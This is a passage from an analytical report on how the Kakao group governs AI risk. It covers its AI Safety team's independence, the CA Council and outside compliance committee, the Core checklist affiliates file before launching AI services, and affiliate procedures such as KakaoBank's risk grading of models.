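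The board's published agendas add little. Kakao lists 18 board meetings for 2023, which dealt mainly with transactions between group companies and the use of Kakao's own shares to pay staff. In July the directors approved new capital for Kakao Brain, then the group's AI research company. No item that year concerned AI safety, which is unsurprising because Kakao ASI did not exist yet. The entries are also brief. When the board replaced the company's risk management officer in February 2023, the whole entry was "Replacing the risk management officer".

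If shareholders approve the split on 17 December 2026, KakaoAI will have a new board. Kim (2026), in *Former KTCorporation CTO Oh Seung-pil Joins Kakao AI as Outside Director*, reports that Oh Seung-pil will be one of its directors. Oh was chief technology officer at KT and led its 2.4 trillion won partnership with Microsoft. Edaily argued in August that the new company's success would depend on letting Chung invest and act quickly while outside experts oversee and advise. Oh should be better able than most outside directors to question a safety evaluation, but only if someone shows it to the board. Under the current rules, that depends largely on what the ERM Committee considers important.

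### Could the safety team delay its own unit's product?

In 2024 the AI Safety team belonged to Kanana X, the unit in charge of Kakao's AI services. Lee Sang-ho headed Kanana X and also chaired the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee. If the team had wanted to delay a Kanana service, it would have had to persuade Lee, who was responsible for launching it, and any objection it took to the subcommittee would also have gone to Lee.

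The team also had duties that could conflict with judging products. According to the technology ethics report, it was working to improve Kakao's public image on AI, and delaying a heavily advertised assistant can damage that image, at least for a while. The team also helped build the guardrail model, so it was partly evaluating its own work when it assessed a service that used the guardrail.

There is still a good case for placing safety staff close to developers. The risk cycle is supposed to begin at the design stage, when changes are easier to make. Safety staff who hear in the first week that a chatbot will have a long memory can argue about what it should remember, but if they hear a month before launch, they may only be able to add a warning. Developers may also admit a problem more readily to a colleague they work with than to an inspector from another department. A separate safety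 unit could be more independent but less well informed, because it would depend on what the developers chose to show it.

The drawback is that the same executive may set the launch date and decide who gets promoted on the safety team. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, staff who know that their boss has promised a service by October may describe a borderline result as acceptable, and may sincerely believe it. There is no sign that Lee Sang-ho ever overruled the team, and an influential boss may have helped it get a hearing from other executives.

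Kakao could remove much of this conflict by keeping safety engineers with the developers but having someone outside the unit decide whether a product is safe enough. KakaoBank does something similar by having its IT audit team, rather than the teams that build its models, run its AI risk assessments.

At Kakao, the ERM Committee is the obvious body to provide that outside judgement. In its English guide to the framework, Kakao says the three-level structure exists partly to verify whether the evaluation results and planned responses are appropriate. But the committee starts from the AI Safety team's own results. If the team had softened a finding under pressure from its unit, the committee might not be able to tell.

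Direct access to the ERM Committee would help. Kakao already gives the leader of its ESG management team this access for reporting climate risks. The AI Safety team shares its results under Kakao ASI, which may give Kim Kyung-hoon similar access. Kakao does not say whether Kim could take a concern to the committee if the executive in charge of the product objected.

The structure seems to have improved in 2025. By September, Lee Sang-ho was responsible for the quality and safety of Kakao's AI, while another executive, Kim Byung-hak, led the development of the Kanana models. If the AI Safety team reported to Lee Sang-ho in this new role, its boss was no longer responsible for building the models it assessed.

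The arrangement didn't last. Lee Sang-ho left the company in January 2026 and Kim Byung-hak followed soon afterwards, as Asia Business Daily reported in February. Kakao had meanwhile reorganised its AI work into an "AI Studio" of six units, which it can set up or close as needed. A company representative said each studio leader would have authority "comparable to that of a founder" and would launch services quickly.

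It is unclear which part of Kakao the AI Safety team has belonged to since then. The team still exists, and the news site ZDNet Korea reported that its leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, gave a talk on 13 October 2026 about detecting the risks of AI agents before they cause harm. If the team is inside AI Studio, it faces the same problem as in 2024, and AI Studio's leaders may have even more freedom to launch. If Kakao moved the team to headquarters alongside the risk management staff, it is more independent but may hear about new products later.

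The group's ethics subcommittee has a new chair, Kim Se-woong, and gained a panel of seven outside advisers in the summer of 2026. *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) reports that they include Kim Myung-ju, director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute, and Jeong Byung-soo of UNICEF. Kakao has promised to reflect their recommendations in its internal AI policies and to publish the panel's activities. The panel could push for clearer rules on who may stop a release, but it only advises on policy and has no say in whether a particular model is released.

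Such rules would be especially useful for AI Studio. A founder normally decides when a product is ready, and a studio leader with similar authority might expect to do the same. Under Kakao ASI, top management makes that decision, and Kakao hasn't explained how this fits with the studio leader's authority.

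## What powers do the group council and the outside compliance committee have?

The CA Council can require affiliates to submit deals for review, and the Compliance and Trust Committee can investigate companies that have signed an agreement with it. Kakao has not announced that either body can stop the release of an AI model. Both deal mainly with money, ownership and legal conduct, so they would probably hear about an affiliate's plan to buy an AI company long before they heard about a chatbot the affiliate built itself.

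### The council's seats and committees

On 2 January 2024 Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, met the chief executives of 13 group companies and announced a rebuilt council, which he would chair jointly with Chung Shin-a, Kakao's incoming chief executive. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Kim Beom-su Leads Group Management* lists the 13 companies as Kakao itself, KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility, Kakao Entertainment, Kakao Games, Kakao Piccoma, Kakao Style, Kakao Healthcare, Kakao Enterprise, Kakao Brain, Kakao Ventures and Kakao Investment. The group had about 130 companies that spring, so only about one in ten had a seat, though these included most of those Korean customers would recognise.

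In February the council formed five committees. All 13 chief executives belonged to the management reform committee, and each could join up to three others.

| Committee in February 2024 | Chair | Work | Closest successor since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management reform | Kim Beom-su | Changes across the whole group | None (it closed in 2025) |
| Strategy | Chung Shin-a | Major group issues, performance targets and investments | Investment and finance offices |
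| Brand communication | Lee Na-ri | Branding and public messages | Supervisor for public relations (Lee Na-ri) |
| ESG | Kwon Dae-yeol | ESG, and contact with the Compliance and Trust Committee | Supervisor for ESG (Kwon Dae-yeol) |
| Responsible management | Kwon Dae-yeol, temporarily | Audits, compliance, ethics and legal matters | Supervisor for compliance (Jeong Jong-wook) |

Each committee studied the matters in its field, and its chair decided what to recommend to each affiliate. The council also had a department that supported the appointment of senior executives, including the affiliates' chief executives. The head of an affiliate could in theory ignore the council's advice on an investment, but would know that the council might have a say in whether they kept the job.

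The council seems to have had real influence. Its work in 2024 included trimming less important affiliates and handling the group's legal risks, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao founder to step down from top decision-making council*. The founder left the council in March 2025 because of his health. The management reform committee closed at the same time, and Chung became the council's only chair.

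### The review before a deal

The council's clearest rule dates from 13 February 2024. It covers new investments, fundraising, share sales and "changes in governance", which here probably means changes in who owns or controls a company. As Kakao describes the rule, a deal goes through these steps:

1. The affiliate brings its plan to the council before making a final decision.
2. The council's committees review the risks.
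3. The affiliate reports to the Compliance and Trust Committee, which can give an opinion.
4. The affiliate makes its final decision.

The affiliate has to undergo the review, but Kakao does not say that it has to pass. An affiliate's board could presumably go ahead with a takeover even if the ESG committee objected. But by then the outside committee and the heads of the group's other large companies might know about the objection, which would discourage most boards.

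The number of companies that must report to the Compliance and Trust Committee is also uncertain. Thirteen belonged to the council, but only six joined the compliance agreement, and the Korean press calls both groups "affiliates under agreement".

In November 2024 the group set out some of the details in three codes of conduct, which it wrote at the compliance committee's suggestion. Asia Business Daily's *If Investment Performance Declines, Subject to Management* reports that investments would go to an "investment table", a meeting centered on the chair of the strategy committee. The chief executives of the affiliates concerned and experts from inside and outside the group could attend, and the legal team had to take part. The group would track each investment's business and financial results for at least three years afterward and mark poor performers for closer management.

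The code on auditing required each affiliate to carry out a regular audit every year and put the responsible management committee in charge of group audits. In some cases, that committee had to send the results of special audits to the outside Compliance and Trust Committee, which gave the outside committee a source of information besides what the affiliates chose to tell it.

### Who sits on the compliance committee, and what can it demand?

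Kakao (2023) announced that Kim So-young, a Supreme Court justice from 2012 to 2018, would chair the committee, and admitted that its own management was in a major crisis. Kim So-young then chose the other six members: a law professor, a business professor, a former chief prosecutor, a former newspaper editor, a management consultant who had co-founded an internet company, and Kim Jung-ho, a Kakao executive whose job was to link the committee to the company (Kakao, 2023). The business professor, Yoo Byung-joon, studies information systems, but Kakao didn't present any member as an expert in AI.

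The committee can oversee only companies that sign an agreement with it, and each company's board has to approve the signing. Kakao, KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility and Kakao Games signed on 11 December 2023, and Kakao Entertainment joined once its board had agreed. Kakao Brain, the AI research company, had a seat on the council but was not among these six companies.

Herald Business (2026) counted only five participating companies by June 2026. Kakao Games was not among them, presumably because LINE Yahoo had taken control of it. The group has more than 80 companies, but the five include the operators of the messenger, the bank, the payments service and the taxi app, where a failure could affect millions of people.

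Asia Business Daily's *Preliminary Review of Acquisition and Stock Transactions... Powerful Subcommittee with Strong Authority* and Kakao's own announcement describe the committee's main powers. It can:

- review major decisions in advance and give an opinion, including decisions on large share trades, accounting treatment, mergers, splits, takeovers, stock market listings and deals between group companies
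- demand that a company investigate itself, or investigate it directly
- request documents when a company may be breaking rules that protect users or other businesses
- give the board its opinion on violations by top executives or compliance officers
- call for the urgent suspension of what Kakao's English text calls "key decision-making entities".

The committee is better equipped to find problems than to stop them, because its opinion does not block a merger and its call for a suspension is not binding. Kakao promised "effective sanctions" when it announced the members, but the only consequence it described for defying the committee was a pledge by its founder, Kim Beom-su. He said he would use his rights as the largest shareholder to ask disobedient subsidiaries "to take full responsibility for their actions and business".

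That pledge is hard to enforce at a listed affiliate such as KakaoBank. Kim Beom-su is Kakao's largest shareholder, so to act against the bank's directors he would have to persuade Kakao to use its votes there. The pledge also made the committee depend on someone it might have to investigate. Prosecutors had accused Kim of manipulating SM Entertainment's share price, although an appeal court cleared him in November 2026 (박, 2026, *정신아 카카오, 김범수 무죄에 "무거운 마음 내려놔…이제 미래 집중"*).

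### What has the committee done?

In the period covered by its first annual report, the compliance committee held 22 meetings and considered 97 agenda items about the affiliates, according to Kakao (2025). In February 2024 it recommended that Kakao work on responsible management, ethical leadership and public trust. Kakao finished carrying out its improvement plans in January 2025.

After the recommendations, the heads of the six participating companies attended a ceremony at which Kakao resolved to obey fair trade law across the group, which the companies were already required to do. The codes on investments and audits were more substantial than this pledge because they changed who had to attend the group's investment discussions and who had to see certain audits.

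According to DigitalToday's (2026) summary of the annual report for 2025, the committee developed measures for judging how well platform companies comply with the law, carried out its first full evaluations and told each affiliate where to improve. It introduced an "investment checklist" that affiliates use to check their own major investments. It also investigated reports of alleged violations, supported staff training, and set criteria for the diversity, independence and fairness of the "ethics committee". The summary omits the affiliates' scores and the number of investigations, the most useful figures for judging how demanding the committee was.

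By June 2026 the committee had completed another evaluation, which examined how far directors and executives took part in compliance work, how the compliance departments operated, and how well each affiliate had adopted the group's systems. Kim So-young said compliance had improved since the previous year. The evaluation can show that a company's compliance department works, but the company could still launch a harmful chatbot if nobody in the department examined it.

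### Does either body review AI?

There is no public sign that either body has reviewed an AI model. AI is not among the council's fields. Kakao's *A Better World Created by Technology and People* lists AI ethics under the "Group Tech Ethics Committee", which Kakao also calls the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee. The council has presumably discussed AI as an investment, but that wouldn't require testing a model.

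Neither Kakao's summary of the compliance committee's first annual report nor DigitalToday's summary of its report for 2025 mentions a review of any AI model, data set or algorithm. Kakao doesn't list the 97 agenda items, so some may have concerned AI.

The committee's clearest involvement in AI governance is its June 2026 workshop, where the subject was a key topic, according to *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management* (Kim, 2026). A lawyer from the firm Kim & Chang lectured the affiliates' compliance officers on the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, and the participants discussed ethical standards and internal controls. Kim So-young said the committee would look further at technology ethics. The press reports do not mention the committee examining any particular system.

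The committee could still investigate an AI case if an affiliate broke the AI Basic Act, because that would be a compliance violation. Employees can also report problems to it anonymously, and Kakao (2024) says that participating companies may not try to identify whistleblowers or punish them. A KakaoBank engineer who believed that managers had hidden a bad test result could use this channel, at least if hiding it might break a law or a company rule.

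Reviewing a transaction is a poor substitute for reviewing a model, even when the transaction involves AI. In a hypothetical case, Kakao Entertainment wants a companion chatbot that talks like a pop star, and it could either buy a start-up that has already made one or have its own engineers build one. The council's review rule would apply to the purchase because it would be a new investment. The rule as Kakao describes it would not apply to building the chatbot in-house, which would involve no outside deal, even if the two products were identical.

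The reviewers of the purchase would read contracts and accounts to check whether the price was fair, whether an executive owned shares in the start-up, and whether the start-up had permission to imitate the singer's voice. Someone reviewing the model would instead hold thousands of test conversations and count the dangerous answers. A careful buyer might order such tests before paying, but the published rule does not require them.

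The review of a purchase also comes before the final decision, while a chatbot can change with every update. The group follows its investments for at least three years, but it looks at business and financial results. If lonely fans became dependent on the chatbot and paid for more hours with it, the investment would look like a success by those measures.

### Why did Kakao dismantle the council's committees?

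Three offices and four supervisors replaced the council's committees in February 2026. Kim Do-young, the head of Kakao Investment, took over the investment office, and Shin Jong-hwan, Kakao's chief financial officer, took over the finance office. Hwang Tae-sun, who had already run personnel matters for the council, leads the personnel office. The council's public relations, public affairs, ESG and compliance staff moved to Kakao's headquarters.

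Kakao explained that it had spent two years strengthening the group's management and now wanted faster decisions and growth. A company representative said in Asia Business Daily's *Removing Committees, Centering on Three Offices* that the council had played a large part in leading decisions, and that affiliates should now take the initiative, using the standards it had set. Kakao kept the three offices because investment, finance and personnel still needed decisions at group level.

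Industry observers cited in the article saw a move away from a council focused on control. The newspaper also wrote that Kakao was strengthening its control over the group's investments and finances. Both readings fit the new structure. Kakao kept firm control of money and senior appointments but relaxed its control of most other areas, including ESG and compliance, the council's fields closest to AI safety.

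The change also left a gap in the review rule, because the committees that were supposed to review each deal no longer exist. The investment office has probably taken over most of their work, but its staff specialise in investment and may give less attention to legal and ethical risks unless the supervisors at headquarters also take part. It is also unclear who now runs group audits, because the responsible management committee ran them and had to pass some results to the compliance committee. Kakao's announcement of the reorganisation doesn't address either point.

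Moving the staff to headquarters could help AI oversight, because compliance officers would be closer to the people who run Kakao's main risk process and might hear earlier about a worrying product. But they now work inside the company they most need to watch. The move changes less than it seems to, because Chung was already both Kakao's chief executive and the council's only chair.

### How independent is the compliance committee?

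Kakao chose the chair of the committee that monitors it, and a Kakao executive has a seat on the committee. That executive now appears to be Jeong Jong-wook, whom Kakao named group compliance supervisor in January 2026. Press reports of the June workshop mention a committee member with the same name. If he is the same person, the committee includes someone who leads the compliance work it evaluates.

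Kakao responds that the chair had full authority to choose the members and that the outside members had no direct connection with the company. An insider can also help a committee find out which department has a document or who made a decision. With one seat in seven, Jeong could not outvote the others, but could still learn about an investigation early. The committee could remove most of this concern by requiring its inside member to leave whenever it discussed the group's own compliance staff.

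Kim So-young, the committee's chair, has shown some independence in public. At the committee's first meeting in December 2023, she said that Kakao itself had caused the public's disappointment and had given too little thought to the people its growth had harmed. Kim Jung-ho, the committee's insider, stayed away from that meeting after publicly alleging corruption inside Kakao and then asking the company to discipline him.

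The relationship has since become friendlier. All six original outside members were still serving in June 2026, although their terms were two years. At the committee's second anniversary in November 2025, Chung hoped it would become a "discussion partner" working towards the same goals. Long service helps members understand a complicated group, but acting as a partner may make it harder for them to order an investigation. Publishing the number and results of its investigations would help outsiders judge whether the committee still challenges the company.

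### The council's hold on affiliates, and its planned end

When Kakao rebuilt the council, Asia Business Daily compared it with Samsung's Future Strategy Office, a headquarters unit that used to direct Samsung's companies. The comparison points to a real difficulty at listed affiliates such as KakaoBank, whose outside shareholders have no vote in a group office that effectively decides for the bank. Kakao replied that the council coordinates interests and builds consensus, and that the affiliates' own chief executives sit on it, but this still gives the outside shareholders no voice.

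Kakao now argues that running the affiliates takes too much of its attention. Kim Do-young, the future head of KakaoX, said that 23 major board decisions over five years, about 85% of the total, had concerned subsidiaries. Subsidiaries were also the subject of 84% of the 32 cases in the past year's internal investment reviews (Lee, 2026, *Seizing the AI Golden Opportunity*). These figures show how many decisions and reviews concerned subsidiaries, but not that oversight held back Kakao's AI. When reporters asked about the reasons for the split, Kim said it was difficult to give specific examples of delayed decisions (Lee, 2026, *Kakao*).

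Kakao plans to disband the council after splitting into KakaoAI and KakaoX, The Investor reports. Kim Do-young argued that the council had existed only because one company both ran KakaoTalk and managed the subsidiaries. Yet about five weeks later, the affiliates' chief executives chose Kim to co-chair the council with Chung, according to *카카오 CA협의체 공동의장에 김도영 카카오X 대표 내정* (박, 2026). The appointment may cover only the months before the split.

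Kakao had planned the split for 1 January 2027 but postponed it by a month in November and by another month in December, as Edaily's *카카오 인적분할 또 한달 연기…카카오모빌리티 연결 제외 전망* (2026) reports. Jie's *Kakao pushes planned split back to March* (2026) reports that shareholders will now vote on 12 February and that the split will take effect on 1 March if they approve it.

Kakao Mobility, one of the group's affiliates, is already moving further from Kakao's control. On 3 December 2026 its board decided to set up its own committee to approve revenue strategies for its products and services. Kakao expects this to lead it to reclassify Kakao Mobility in its accounts from a subsidiary to an associate, a company it influences but doesn't control. Kakao would remain the largest shareholder but have a weaker claim to tell Kakao Mobility how to run its services.

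The compliance committee could outlast the council because its authority comes from separate agreements with the companies. But KakaoX is legally the continuation of today's Kakao, while KakaoAI, which will run KakaoTalk and build the Kanana models, will be a new company. Unless the split transfers Kakao's agreement to KakaoAI, the committee won't be able to investigate KakaoAI until KakaoAI's board approves a new agreement.

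## How does AI risk at affiliates reach the group?

The group learns about AI risk at affiliates mainly through a form and a monthly meeting. An affiliate that belongs to the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee must complete the Core checklist before it launches or updates an AI service, and send the signed form to the subcommittee. Kakao's published rules give the subcommittee no power to reject the form. Each affiliate decides whether its service is safe enough, and their methods differ widely.

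### From sharing notes to common policies

Kakao's first group-wide ethics body was the Community Technology Ethics Committee, set up in July 2022. Kang reported in *Kakao Establishes Korea's First 'Technology Ethics Committee' to Strengthen Social Responsibility* that Lee Chae-young, head of Kakao's technology division, would chair it. Its eight members included the chief technology officers of Kakao Games and Kakao Entertainment. The committee was to improve policies on AI ethics, risk assessment and algorithmic transparency. Each participating company also had to set up its own technology ethics unit, which probably explains why so many affiliates now have an ethics committee.

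Kakao later called the 2022 body a "consensus" organisation, in which eight companies reported on their own ethics work and agreed on a general direction. The committee did a little more than this suggests. It met 11 times in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report* (2023), and that year it produced the group's guidelines for responsible AI and a self-assessment tool. But it doesn't seem to have required every member to complete a check before releasing a product.

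In April 2024, the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee replaced an earlier committee, as part of the CA Council's ESG committee. Kakao's 2024 technology ethics report lists ten member companies. Seven had belonged to the old committee: Kakao itself, KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility, Kakao Games, Kakao Entertainment and the cloud company Kakao Enterprise. The new members were Kakao Style, Kakao Healthcare and DK Techin, an IT company that had absorbed the eighth old member, Kakao Brain.

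The subcommittee writes policies that apply to all ten. In its first year it added the user autonomy principle to the guidelines, introduced the Core checklist, and set rules for how employees may use outside generative AI tools at work.

The companies' heads of technology ethics meet monthly to agree on a direction. The staff who do the daily work then hold their own monthly meeting to turn it into plans, which they take back to their companies. A small group-level ethics team supports both meetings. Lee Sang-ho, who chaired the subcommittee until he left in January 2026, described the method as "separately yet together", meaning that the subcommittee outlines a policy and each affiliate fills in the details.

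The subcommittee still depends on consensus among the affiliates' representatives. The main change is that the policies they agree on apply to every affiliate. This is a sensible arrangement for legally separate companies, since a bank is more likely to follow a rule that its own executive helped write. But it also means the subcommittee is unlikely to adopt a rule that any large affiliate strongly dislikes.

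### How 63 questions became seven items

The self-assessment tool of November 2023 had 63 questions. A task force of planners, service staff and developers spent several months drafting it and then tested it inside Kakao. The questions were organized by stage of an AI system's life cycle and linked to the nine principles the guidelines had at the time, so a developer preparing training data could find the questions for that stage and see which principles they served.

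Sixty-three questions are a lot to answer for every update of every service in ten companies, so the subcommittee chose seven items that it thought every team should check. It agreed on this shorter version, the Core checklist, in June 2024. Kakao's timeline dates the checklist to September, so the companies probably began using it then. The checklist covers four stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, building the model and the service, and operation and monitoring.

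Kakao hasn't published all seven checklist items, but it mentions two, bias and transparency, in its English guide to the framework. One of the checklist's main references is the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's tool for assessing AI's effects on human rights (Kakao, 2025).

According to the English guide, the checklist establishes whether the seven items "were fully considered" during development. This is a low bar, because a team could find bias, launch anyway, and still truthfully report that it had fully considered the issue. The actual form may also require test results, but the public description doesn't mention them.

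The operation stage is also awkward for a new service, because a team that hasn't launched can only describe how it plans to monitor the product. The form should be more useful at the first update, when the team has complaints and failures to report.

The subcommittee agreed on the checklist in June 2024, when the guidelines had nine principles. Kakao added a tenth, on user autonomy, that autumn. Unless Kakao has since revised the checklist, it may contain nothing about people becoming dependent on an AI.

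If Kakao Entertainment's engineers built a pop-star chatbot in-house, the council's review of deals would not apply to it, but the Core checklist would, which closes an important gap in the group's oversight. The engineers would have to answer for the chatbot's data, its biases and its openness with users, but they might never have to say what happens to a teenager who talks to it for three hours a night.

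### Can the subcommittee reject a checklist?

A completed checklist takes this route:

1. The affiliate's technology leader or AI leader fills in the form, and its head of technology ethics takes responsibility for it.
2. The affiliate's lawyers review it.
3. The affiliate's chief executive signs it.
4. The affiliate submits it to the subcommittee, which keeps it.

Kakao says that affiliates must "pass" the checklist with their chief executive's approval before they release anything. The affiliate's own chief executive therefore decides whether a service passes. Kakao does not describe the subcommittee returning a form, asking for changes or delaying a launch.

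Kakao's report doesn't say that the subcommittee can send a checklist back, even in the two pages about the checklist, where such a power would naturally be mentioned. This is fairly strong evidence that the subcommittee can't, because Kakao mentions similar powers elsewhere in the report. According to the report, KakaoBank's governance team can ask for corrections, and developers at Kakao act on comments from the AI Guardians task force.

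The subcommittee's membership suggests the same conclusion, because it consists of the heads of technology ethics, who are responsible for the forms. To reject a form, a member would have to overrule a colleague whose company might be judging that member's product the next month.

Some evidence suggests that the group can catch risks at affiliates before launch. Kakao says the subcommittee checks for risks in advance and responds to them, which would be hard to do without reading the forms. In an account of a UN forum, Kakao also said that it deals with technological risks before services launch. A chair who saw something alarming could call the affiliate's chief executive, and few chief executives would ignore the call. But this influence is informal and depends on somebody reading the form in time, and Kakao has not announced a waiting period between filing and launch.

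A veto would be difficult to justify legally at a listed affiliate, but a form has some value even if nobody can reject it. The signature makes it hard for a chief executive to claim later that nobody mentioned the risk. An investigator could also compare what the company wrote with what went wrong. If several affiliates used the same outside model, their forms might also reveal a common weakness.

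The subcommittee could go further by returning incomplete forms, or by requiring an affiliate to answer its questions in writing before a launch. The chief executive would still decide, but would have to explain the decision to somebody outside the company.

Kakao has not published a rule requiring affiliates to report AI failures after launch, or a deadline for doing so. Lee Sang-ho wrote that the members discuss problems quickly whenever they arise. They can do that only if the affiliate raises the problem, and an affiliate embarrassed by its chatbot has a reason to delay.

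### What do the affiliates do themselves?

The group relies on each affiliate's judgement, so the quality of the affiliates' own procedures matters a great deal. The table shows the procedures that five affiliates had in 2024, apart from the chief executive's signature on the Core checklist.

| Affiliate | Who reviews AI | Published risk grades | Other published controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| KakaoBank | IT audit team | High, medium, low | The chief AI governance officer must approve high-risk models |
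| Kakao Pay | Ethics committee under the chief technology officer | None | Compulsory self-check before launch, and alerts when an algorithm changes |
| Kakao Entertainment | Technology planning team, with ethics staff in each service | None | Electronic approval by management |
| Kakao Games | Ethics committee drawn from three divisions | None, but eight types of risk | Outside experts advise on cases of possible bias |
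| Kakao Mobility | Ethics committee | None | General guidance to developers |

Kakao Entertainment is the affiliate most closely tied to the group's procedure. In September 2024 it put the Core checklist into its electronic approval system, and services must go through it from the planning stage. Its technology planning team passes group policies on to staff. Employees who want to use an outside generative AI tool must tell the team why they need it, how long they will use it and what data they will enter, and the team decides whether to give them access.

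Kakao Games designed its list of eight risk types around games. They include unfair odds on randomized items that players buy, excessive play, spending limits and prejudice in character design. A general checklist for ten companies could easily miss some of these. But Kakao Games has not published a scale for deciding which risks are serious or a rule on who must approve them.

Kakao Mobility has published the least. Beyond the principles it adopted from Kakao, its policy is essentially a promise to put the benefit and safety of customers and other stakeholders first and to keep improving its algorithms. Its ethics committee informs management about problems and gives developers guidance. When the company changed how it assigns taxis in 2024, Kakao attributed the change to repeated requests from taxi operators' associations. Surprisingly, the company has published no grades, even though its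 dispatch algorithm affects how much drivers earn.

Kakao Pay regularly inspects the algorithms behind 12 services that compare loans, savings and insurance or recommend cards. If a file containing one of these algorithms changes, the system sends an alert, and two departments check the reason. Unlike a checklist, the alerts don't depend on someone remembering to fill in a form, so they can catch changes that nobody reported.

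The two financial companies have the strongest controls, and both started before the group did. KakaoBank adopted its AI governance policy in September 2023, partly, it says, to comply with financial rules on AI. Kakao Pay introduced its own checklist in February 2024. The group's policies therefore contributed little to the best affiliate system, although they may have done more for companies without a demanding regulator.

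### One KakaoBank model, step by step

KakaoBank has a service that checks text messages for fraud, known as "smishing". A customer copies a suspicious message into the bank's app, which uses a language model built by the bank's research lab to assess whether it is a scam and explain why. In Kakao's example, the message appears to come from a child who says their phone is broken and asks a parent to reply.

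Under the bank's rules, the developers of such a model enter it in a central register during planning. The IT audit team then decides whether the governance rules apply to it. If they do, the developers fill in a risk form, the audit team may interview them, and the model receives a grade.

Kakao doesn't say which grade the smishing model received. A "low" grade could be reasonable because the model only gives advice and can't move money. A "high" grade could also be justified, because people consult the model while a fraudster is pressuring them, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing.

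The grade determines which checks and approvals a model needs. For a low-risk model, the team may choose whether to follow the bank's checks for each stage of development. A medium-risk model must go through them, and the audit team reviews the team's answers and can demand corrections. A high-risk model also needs the approval of the chief AI governance officer. After launch, the bank repeats the compliance review and measures the model's performance at regular intervals, such as every month or quarter.

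The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the grade. Suppose a bank's customers use an AI model to check 100,000 messages a month, of which 10,000 are scams. The model catches 98% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine messages. It would be right 98.9% of the time, but it would still tell 200 customers that a fraudulent message was safe. A bank that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a rise in this most harmful kind of error.

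KakaoBank's IT audit team writes the policy, sets the grading criteria, carries out the risk assessments and reviews compliance. This is a weakness because the team may not notice mistakes in criteria it set itself.

As a subcommittee member, the bank must also file a Core checklist for a service like this, whatever its risk grade. Even a low-risk model whose developers had skipped the bank's voluntary checks would need one. But no published rule requires the bank to tell the subcommittee the grade, so the group could receive one checklist for a model that recommends savings accounts and another for a model that detects loan fraud, with no sign of which deserves a closer look.

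### How central is the "control tower"?

Kakao calls the subcommittee a "control tower" in the group section of its 2024 report. In the same report, the chief technology officer of Kakao Enterprise calls it an "independent advisory body" within the CA Council. "Advisory" describes the subcommittee's role in individual cases better than "control tower", though the officer may have chosen the words loosely.

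The two descriptions are consistent if they refer to different jobs. The subcommittee can require its members to adopt a common procedure, and the members did act on it. Kakao Enterprise reorganised its own ethics committee in October 2024 to work with the subcommittee, then checked a search service and a call-centre service under the group's policy. But the subcommittee has no published authority over what an affiliate decides after following the procedure.

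Affiliates also differ in how they describe their connection to the group. Kakao's report has chapters on eight affiliates, each with a chart of who oversees AI. Five charts include the group ethics team. The charts for KakaoBank, Kakao Games and Kakao Entertainment omit it, even though Kakao Entertainment uses the group's checklist. Kakao Style is a member but has no chapter, so its procedures are unknown.

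The subcommittee's ten members made up about 8% of the 128 companies the regulator counted in the group in May 2024. That share understates the subcommittee's reach, because the members run several of the group's most widely used services, and many of the other companies are small and may build no AI. But SM Entertainment and the comics company Kakao Piccoma are not listed as members. If SM Entertainment built the pop-star chatbot, the published rules would not require it to complete the Core checklist.

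AI risk at five companies could also reach the group through the Compliance and Trust Committee. Digital Today (2026) reports that the committee now wants to establish technology ethics suited to the age of AI. All five companies already belong to the subcommittee, so this second route would not extend coverage to any others.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 the subcommittee added its checklist for protecting children and teenagers. Besides UNICEF's method, it draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Korea Communications Commission's standards for companies' youth protection officers, as Asia Business Daily reported. The article doesn't say that affiliates must complete the checklist before a launch. Kakao also made a training video on technology ethics and "encouraged" affiliates to use it, which is much weaker language than it uses for the Core checklist.

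In February 2026, the CA Council dissolved its ESG committee, which the subcommittee had belonged to. By July, Kim Se-woong chaired the subcommittee, and its new name left out the word "Group". In October, ZDNet Korea described the subcommittee as preparing Kakao's policies, then reviewing and spreading them together with participating affiliates. The 2024 report had described unified policies for the whole group. The difference in wording may mean nothing, but it would also fit a body that now belongs more to Kakao and less to the affiliates.

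The subcommittee now also records whether companies carry out its policies and shares those records with outside bodies. This is better than filing forms away, but its value depends on who receives the records and how detailed they are.

The subcommittee has probably also lost a member, Kakao Games, because Kakao no longer controls the company. When the privacy officers of Kakao companies issued a joint declaration in August, ZDNet Korea named seven companies, and Kakao Games was not among them. If Kakao Games has left the subcommittee, it no longer has to file checklists with Kakao, although its games carry the same risks as before. Its own ethics committee would then matter more, if the new owner keeps it.

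The privacy declaration also shows that the group still prefers to coordinate through shared values. The officers agreed on values such as user sovereignty, and each company then presented its own policies.

Kakao is preparing a replacement for at least part of its AI rules. A standard called "Spirit" sets out what its AI should respect, including safety, privacy and user autonomy, and one called "Norma" explains how staff should put this into practice. Norma builds on Korea's national AI ethics principles of August 2026, which are non-binding and rest on human dignity, the common good and sustainability (Lee, 2026, *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*). The two standards come with a new implementation checklist, and all three documents were in the final stage of review in October.

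The new checklist would match controls to the type of service and its risk, much as KakaoBank's grades do. It would also account for AI agents. Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager for AI safety at Kakao, pointed out that an agent's chain of actions can be a problem even when each of its answers is fine. An affiliate whose agent books and pays for taxis would need a checklist that covers the whole chain. It isn't clear yet whether affiliates will have to use the new checklist or whether it will replace the old one.

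Kakao has separately updated its own framework to Kakao ASI 2.0, which divides AI risks into three types, five dangers and 12 detailed risks, with test scenarios for each. At the same October conference, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads the AI Safety team, acknowledged that it is hard to put every service through the full review, so Kakao also gives its staff guidelines in advance, including the Core checklist, ZDNet Korea reported. The seven-item checklist may therefore be the main safety check before release for some of Kakao's own services.

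### Seven outside advisers

The subcommittee's panel of outside experts first met in June 2026 and held its first regular meeting on 29 July. Kim Myung-ju of the state's AI Safety Research Institute and Jeong Byung-soo of UNICEF sit on it with five professors. Lee names the professors as Lee Min-seok (software), Lee Sang-wook (philosophy), Byeon Sun-yong (ethics education), Yoo Jae-yeon (social innovation) and Lee Won-tae, who teaches at Kookmin University.

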